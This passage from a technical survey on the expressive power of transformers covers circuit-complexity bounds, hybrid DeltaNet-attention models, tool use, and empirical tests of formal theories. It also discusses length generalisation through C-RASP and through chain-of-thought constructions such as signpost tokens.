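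*Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) cites a broader result that no faster-than-quadratic alternative can even approximately capture all pairwise correlations as texts grow. Proofs of this kind usually assume the strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has now been refuted, or a related conjecture, so this one may have lost its support.

### Adding recurrent layers

A recurrent layer updates a fixed-size state at every token, so the TC0 bound doesn't automatically cover it. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, which multiplies its state by a decay factor and a matrix I − 2βkkᵀ, where the token determines the number β and the unit vector k. For β = 1 and k = (1, −1)/√2, this matrix swaps two entries, which is the operation needed to track cups.

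A recurrent network's fixed-size state cannot store a long text, so hybrid networks add attention to look things up in the text. Merrill and colleagues describe a task that uses both kinds of layer. The input contains n bits, five pointers to them and n swaps of the pointers, and the network must return the bit that the first pointer ends on. The recurrent layers track the pointers, and attention fetches the bit. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer alone can do this in a single pass. A recurrent network alone cannot do it either, because its state is too small to hold the bits. With enough blank tokens, the hybrid can solve every problem in NC1.

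*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves a similar advantage at constant precision without relying on a conjecture. The task is to report whether a requested bit differs from the parity of the whole string. A network with one recurrent layer and two attention layers can do this in a single pass. Attention alone needs a number of reasoning tokens that grows like a power of n, and recurrence alone needs at least n − 1 bits of state, however many tokens it generates.

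Merrill and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid that replaces the sliding-window layers of Olmo 3, a comparable transformer. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On a long-context test at 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but part of that gain came from handling positions differently. When it handled positions the same way as Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9. These results favour hybrids but don't show that better state tracking is the cause.

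Recurrent layers cannot replace full attention everywhere. Ye and colleagues prove that one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent layers cannot compose two functions on long enough inputs, whereas three full-attention layers can. The result covers only inputs far longer than any real text, because the proof requires the number of heads times their dimension times the precision to be at most n^(1/1024), where n is the input length. This limit is about 1.01 for a million tokens. For GPT-3 the product is 196,608, so the theorem would apply only to inputs of at least about 10^5,421 tokens.

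### Tools and external memory

Tools can increase a system's power more than any change to its attention. One short command can start a program that runs for billions of steps, so the number of reasoning tokens no longer limits the total computation. Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out in *Position* that a system able to run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever its network can do. This result assumes the programs have unlimited memory, and it is not evidence about the transformer itself.

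Cui and colleagues model a deployed system as a network with a fixed window and fixed precision, plus a program that chooses which tokens enter the window. The system's power then depends on this program:

- If it compresses old text into a summary of fixed size, the system has constant working memory and recognises only regular languages. (The summarised chains of thought discussed earlier avoid this because their window grows with the memory required.)
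- If it moves the window forward by one token at a time and adds each new token to the end of the text, the text acts as a queue. This gives the system memory proportional to the input.

Proofs that rely on a growing context window or growing precision describe a family of models and do not show that a deployed transformer is Turing-complete. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, however, the weights stay the same and only the arithmetic precision and the context window grow.

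*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* likewise proves that no single fixed-precision transformer can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. Adding a memory and simple tools removes the limit. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) isolates the role of memory, though for recurrent models instead of transformers. A tool with M memory states and a similarly limited interface adds the equivalent of at most about log₂ M bits of internal state, or ten bits for 1,024 states, while a single unlimited tape makes the model Turing-complete. These theorems show that suitable networks exist, but they don't establish how often a trained model gives its tools the right commands.

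### Usual success

A network that is wrong on a single string fails to recognise a language, but a user may be content with 99% accuracy. On some problems, a network can be right most of the time without being right on every input. In Xu and Sato's experiments, a network with only two loops solved 80.8% of graph-connectivity problems of size 32, and one with four loops solved 95.8%. On sequences of 64 permutations, however, two and four loops both scored 0.8%, about the same as guessing among the 120 orderings of five objects, while six loops scored 100%.

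For permutations, a worst-case limit does carry over to typical inputs. Take any sequence g₁, g₂, g₃, … and choose random permutations r₁, r₂, r₃, …. The disguised sequence

g₁r₁, r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, r₂⁻¹g₃r₃, …

is completely random, yet its product is the original product followed by the last r, which is easy to undo. Suppose a constant-depth network were right on 60% of random sequences at every length. A circuit could run it on many disguised copies in parallel and take the most common answer, and would then be right on every sequence. If TC0 circuits cannot solve all of NC1, even with a separate circuit for each length, no such network exists.

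This argument works because every permutation can be undone. Graph connectivity has no such structure, so its worst-case limit doesn't settle whether transformers can solve it on typical graphs. Merrill and Sabharwal note that limits on exact solutions often extend to approximate ones, but each extension needs its own proof. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) examines an average-case measure, the average number of input bits that would each reverse the answer if flipped. This number is proportional to n for PARITY and to √n for majority, but it predicts what transformers learn rather than what they can express.

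Testing cannot easily establish exact success either. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) considers finite-precision transformers with saturated attention and no mask. For some functions, polynomially many labelled examples are enough to rule out every other function that a small architecture can compute. With one more head and a few more vector entries, the same functions can require exponentially many examples, because the larger network can store a wrong answer for a few inputs without changing any other answer.

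## Whether the theory predicts what trained transformers learn

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a transformer, starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly to reduce the error on the training examples. It can fail to fit the examples even when perfect weights exist. It can also find weights that fit every example but fail on longer inputs.

PARITY is the standard example of a language that trained transformers fail to fit, even though it lies in TC0 and Chiang and Cholak gave explicit transformer weights for it. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson trained four-layer transformers on eight-bit strings in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, and accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs. Only 256 such strings exist, and the training set had 65,536 examples, so the networks must have seen practically every string many times.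 No theorem about long inputs explains this failure, because a lookup table with 256 rows would have been enough to fit the data.

Altabaa and colleagues favour an explanation that Hahn and Rofin proposed in 2024. Flipping any single bit of a string reverses its parity. Hahn and Rofin showed that a transformer computing such a sensitive function is also sensitive to small changes in its weights. The weights that compute parity therefore lie in sharp, isolated minima of the training error, which are hard to find by gradient descent. More informative training targets can help. London and Kanade's networks learned parity once they were trained with hints about intermediate counts.

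### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues worked out what seven theories predict for 19 tasks, proving new results where the literature had no answer. The tasks include majority, parity, binary addition, matching brackets, looking up list entries and finding paths in graphs. They compared the predictions with three measurements:

- **Learning:** They trained a four-layer network of width 256 on inputs of one size at a time, from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 examples.
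- **Longer inputs:** They trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding.
- **Pretrained models:** They gave five large language models a description and three solved examples, with reasoning turned off, at sizes up to 128.

A task counted as easy if at least one trained network or language model reached 90% accuracy at every size up to the largest, on a scale where guessing scores 0%. For the first and last measurements, only accuracy at the largest size counted. The table shows how many predictions were right.

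| Theory | Predicts that a task is easy if | Learning | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star-free | It is a star-free language | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | It is in AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | It is in TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | A program that compares counts solves it | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Many machines with small memories solve it in a constant number of message rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
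| BAPO | At any split of the text, a constant amount of information from the first part is enough to finish the task | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | The average number of bits that would each flip the answer grows more slowly than the input | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

Predictions that a task would be hard were more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. For learning, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions across all seven theories were right, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. Part of this difference comes from the choice of tasks, since 11 of the 19 turned out to be hard. But there is also a logical reason, since a task can fall inside an upper bound such as TC0 without a transformer being able to compute it. Even when a theory supplies weights that solve a task, training may not find them.

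The theory can also predict a failure correctly for the wrong reason. Trained transformers fail to learn parity, as the star-free and AC0 bounds predict, but softmax transformers can express it, so the failure has another cause.

Majority is the clearest case of a task wrongly predicted to be hard. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO all rule it out because their attention cannot average over the text. The small networks learned majority and still solved it on inputs eight times as long as the longest in training.

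C-RASP has the opposite weakness. Its attention always averages evenly, so it cannot choose tokens by their content. This wrongly rules out a simple form of induction, in which the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and returns the token that followed it. The small networks learned this task, and 5 of the 27 combinations still solved it on the longest inputs. However, the networks could chain two such lookups only at size 8 and could never chain three, although every theory with a prediction except C-RASP classifies both tasks as easy.

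Several other failures seem to come from training. Binary addition is in AC0, but the networks learned it only for short numbers. Their results varied widely between runs and improved with more data. The networks also failed to learn to check whether a given link appears in a graph until the training included a question about every link instead of only a final answer.

Unlike the small networks, pretrained models failed majority at the largest size but succeeded at checking for a link. The only other task they solved was detecting whether all or any of the bits are 1. A prediction that every task is hard would have been right for 15 of the 17, more than any of the theories got right. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to size 128, with exceptions including addition and brackets. The seven theories concern single forward passes, so they don't apply to this result.

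### Sudoku: a larger network or longer numbers

If a trained network fails on long chains of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction suggests using higher numerical precision, while Brösamle and Eckstein's, in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, suggests using a larger network.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested both remedies on difficult Sudoku puzzles. They trained networks to imitate a standard search algorithm, which picks the empty cell with the fewest possible digits, tries those digits in order, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. At each step the network writes the cell and its remaining candidates. Each network had a width of 512 and eight attention heads, and was trained on 20 billion tokens.

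A six-layer network learned the algorithm when it periodically replaced its old text with a summary. Without summaries, the six-layer network trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens became inaccurate well before that length. Adding two layers gave near-perfect accuracy up to the full 16,384 tokens. Switching the six-layer network from bfloat16 to 32-bit activations made almost no difference.

This supports increasing size rather than precision in practice, but it is a weak test of the precision theory because Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation would not work at this length in either format. By the earlier estimate of 5 log₂ i bits, the simulation needs about 70 significant bits at token 16,384, and a 32-bit float has 24. The experiment also does not confirm the other theory's numbers. Brösamle and Eckstein's formula requires 43 layers for a context of 16,384 tokens, even before the conversion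 to softmax, but eight were enough here. The two extra layers also added a third more parameters, which might have helped for reasons other than depth.

Brösamle and Eckstein caution that their experiments don't yet show that six layers are too few. When they trained the six-layer network on 50 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, it improved substantially on short chains but still degraded sharply on long ones, and they say that longer runs with other training settings are necessary. They also stress that expressivity doesn't generally imply learnability, since their own theorem about regular languages overestimates what transformers learn. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with permutations, depth helped far more than width, which is further evidence for adding layers, but those experiments didn't vary precision.

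The summaries allowed much longer computations. A 12-layer network with a width of 768 and 85 million parameters was trained only on puzzles whose full chains had at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which required between one and nine million tokens each. Training on harder puzzles hardly changed these results, but lowering the limit to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of hardest puzzles solved to 69.

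This success depends on the fact that hard Sudoku puzzles take longer to search than easy ones but need about as much memory, so every segment between summaries looks much like those in training. A task whose memory requirement grows with its difficulty would need longer summaries than the network was trained on.

### Length generalisation and C-RASP

A network generalises in length if it stays accurate on inputs longer than those in its training data. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) cite an example from addition in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. Models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, but models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones. Neither model size nor the number of examples of the same length was the deciding factor.

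Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that transformers generalise in length on exactly those tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a programming language modelled on attention. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* made the idea precise with a related language, C-RASP. Its main operation, written #[φ], counts the positions up to and including the current one where φ is true. A program can compare weighted sums of such counts and use the answers in further counts:

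- #[a] > #[b] checks whether a's are in the majority.
- Brackets match if #[(] ≥ #[)] at every position and the two counts are equal at the end.

No C-RASP program recognises PARITY. The theorem behind the conjecture concerns an idealised learner that always picks the simplest transformer that is correct on every string up to length n. If the task has a suitable program, the transformer it picks also works on longer strings once n is large enough. The theorem doesn't give a value for n.

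Yang and colleagues prove that no computable formula can give, from the sizes of any two C-RASP programs, a string length by which any difference between them must show up. This holds even if the programs' counts are nested only two deep. With such a formula, an algorithm could compare two programs by trying all strings up to that length. It could then decide whether a program accepts any string at all by comparing it with one that always rejects.

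No algorithm can decide this, because C-RASP programs can encode equations in whole numbers. To encode n · m, a program accepts strings of the form

xⁿ (zⁿ y uⁿ v)ᵐ,

which contain n x's, m y's and nm z's. For 2 · 3, the string is xx zzyuuv zzyuuv zzyuuv, with six z's. The program can check the block lengths by counting. At each y, the z's must outnumber the u's by the number of x's, and at each v there must be as many z's as u's. Programs for several equations can be combined into one that accepts a string only if all the equations have a common solution. By a famous theorem, no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists.

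This is a worst case over all programs, and simple tasks can be much easier. For programs without nested counts, such as majority, Chen, Ma and Li had already found a bound quadratic in the size of the program's constants.

Fixed precision also restores a computable bound on the necessary training length. Yang and colleagues show that transformers that round to a fixed number of bits, even inside attention, match a fragment of C-RASP that can count only up to a threshold. This fragment is equivalent to Li and Cotterell's past-only logic, though often far more concise. The necessary training length is at most exponential in the size of the network, and some networks need training texts that long. For example, a one-layer network with p bits of precision can check whether a text contains at least 2ᵖ a's. For p = 20, it rejects every text shorter than about a million tokens, so shorter training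 texts can't distinguish it from a network that always rejects.

### How much training data is enough

The conjecture on its own makes a wrong prediction for a bounded form of parity. Let PARITYₖ be the strings with an even number of a's, but at most 2k of them. A program can list the allowed counts:

#[a] = 0 or #[a] = 2 or … or #[a] = 2k.

The conjecture therefore implies that transformers generalise in length on PARITYₖ for every k, but in experiments they fail at moderate values of k, such as 50.

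Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, resolve this by also considering the number of training strings. They prove that a number of strings exponential in the program's size is enough. The program above for PARITYₖ has a size proportional to k, so this number is exponential in k. The program for "more than k a's" needs only about log k symbols, because it writes k in binary, so the number is only polynomial in k. Their trained networks generalised almost perfectly on this counting task.

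The previous bound was doubly exponential because it allowed for every string of exponential length. Zetzsche and colleagues show that highly compressible strings are enough to distinguish the programs. For example, a thousand a's followed by a b can be written as "a, 1,000 times, then b". Each description has polynomial length, so there are only exponentially many of them. Their result fits the failures on PARITYₖ, but as an upper bound it doesn't prove that so many strings are necessary.

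If training tokens are limited, a few long strings can be better than many short ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn prove this for fixed-precision transformers in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. They describe all the differences between the learned network and the correct one with an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Let C be a bound on the length of the automaton's longest chain of states. If the alphabet has s symbols, each random symbol moves the automaton to a new state with probability at least 1/s, until it reaches a state it can never leave.

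Suppose s = 2 and C = 20. In the worst case, a random string of length 20 reaches the end of the chain only if every symbol moves the automaton forward, which happens about once in a million strings. At length 40, at least half of the strings reach the end, so doubling the length reduces the number of strings needed for the guarantee by a factor of at least 500,000. Making the strings longer than 40 helps little, and adding more examples helps more.

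Henry and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary training, testing networks on strings five times as long as the training strings. More complex tasks required longer training strings and more of them, while network size had surprisingly little effect. The theorem does not yet give usable numbers for real models, because its constants depend on how many values the number format can represent. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) is another attempt to connect programs with the number of examples needed, but it has no experiments yet.

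### Do chains of thought generalise to longer inputs?

A network that learns to simulate a Turing machine on short inputs may fail when the chain is longer. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) study this question using C-RASP theory in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They prove that if a C-RASP program with the usual kinds of position information can generate every token of a chain from a fixed vocabulary, the problem it solves is in TC0.

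Chains of thought with a guarantee of length generalisation therefore cannot solve problems outside TC0. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the idealised learner will not reliably extend a chain that tracks the five cups. More precisely, for any problem outside TC0, the learner fails at infinitely many training lengths under some rule for how fast the test length grows.

Kraus and colleagues identify two operations that cause the difficulty: copying text that contains repetitions, and finding the most recent of several matching tokens. The earlier simulation uses the second to read its tape. Their simulation avoids both by changing what the chain records.

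Each tape cell gets a unique label, called a signpost token, which the network writes whenever the head visits that cell. The network also records changes instead of values. If a cell starts at 0 and the machine later writes 1, 0 and 1, the chain contains the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. The cell has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so its value is now 1. The order of the changes doesn't matter, so the network can count them instead of searching for the latest write.

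With unlimited signposts, this method can simulate every Turing machine using a number of tokens proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length. Length generalisation is also guaranteed for an idealised learner. Jiang and colleagues' counting construction has a similar guarantee with a fixed vocabulary, but its chains of thought are exponentially long.

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer networks with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested them on up to 60. For parity, the chain starts with "even" and adds a word for each 1 in the input, alternating between "odd" and "even". On 1 1 0 1 it is "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. Networks trained on this format stayed accurate at twice the training length, while those trained on an ordinary format failed. For permutations of five objects, networks trained with signposts performed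 well up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved performance further. These figures come from the three best of seven runs.

The ideas also helped pretrained models. Three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters generally did better on permutations and logical formulas, especially longer ones, when the worked examples included numbers as markers. They also predicted the final values of variables in a program more accurately when comments in the code recorded each old and new value.

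Real models have a finite vocabulary, but their context window is also finite, and Kraus and colleagues point out that a window of N tokens needs at most N/2 signposts. They are more concerned that the guarantee assumes an idealised learner instead of gradient descent, and that it may be unclear how to write everyday reasoning as a list of changes.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer softmax transformer trained by gradient descent learns one kind of task, applying a series of actions to a state. The task includes tracking a single object through permutations of five objects, which is NC1-complete. The result doesn't contradict the TC0 barrier, because the inputs label the steps with an alphabet that grows with the problem size.

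How well a trained network generalises to longer chains depends on the actions. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with rotations of a wheel, a network trained on short chains can solve much longer ones. With permutations, many actions move an object from one given place to another. The irrelevant actions draw attention away from the right one, and the network generalises only to a constant multiple of its training length. Huang and colleagues prove that the network can overcome this by training on its own answers. Each round doubles the length it can handle, up to the maximum that their setting allows.
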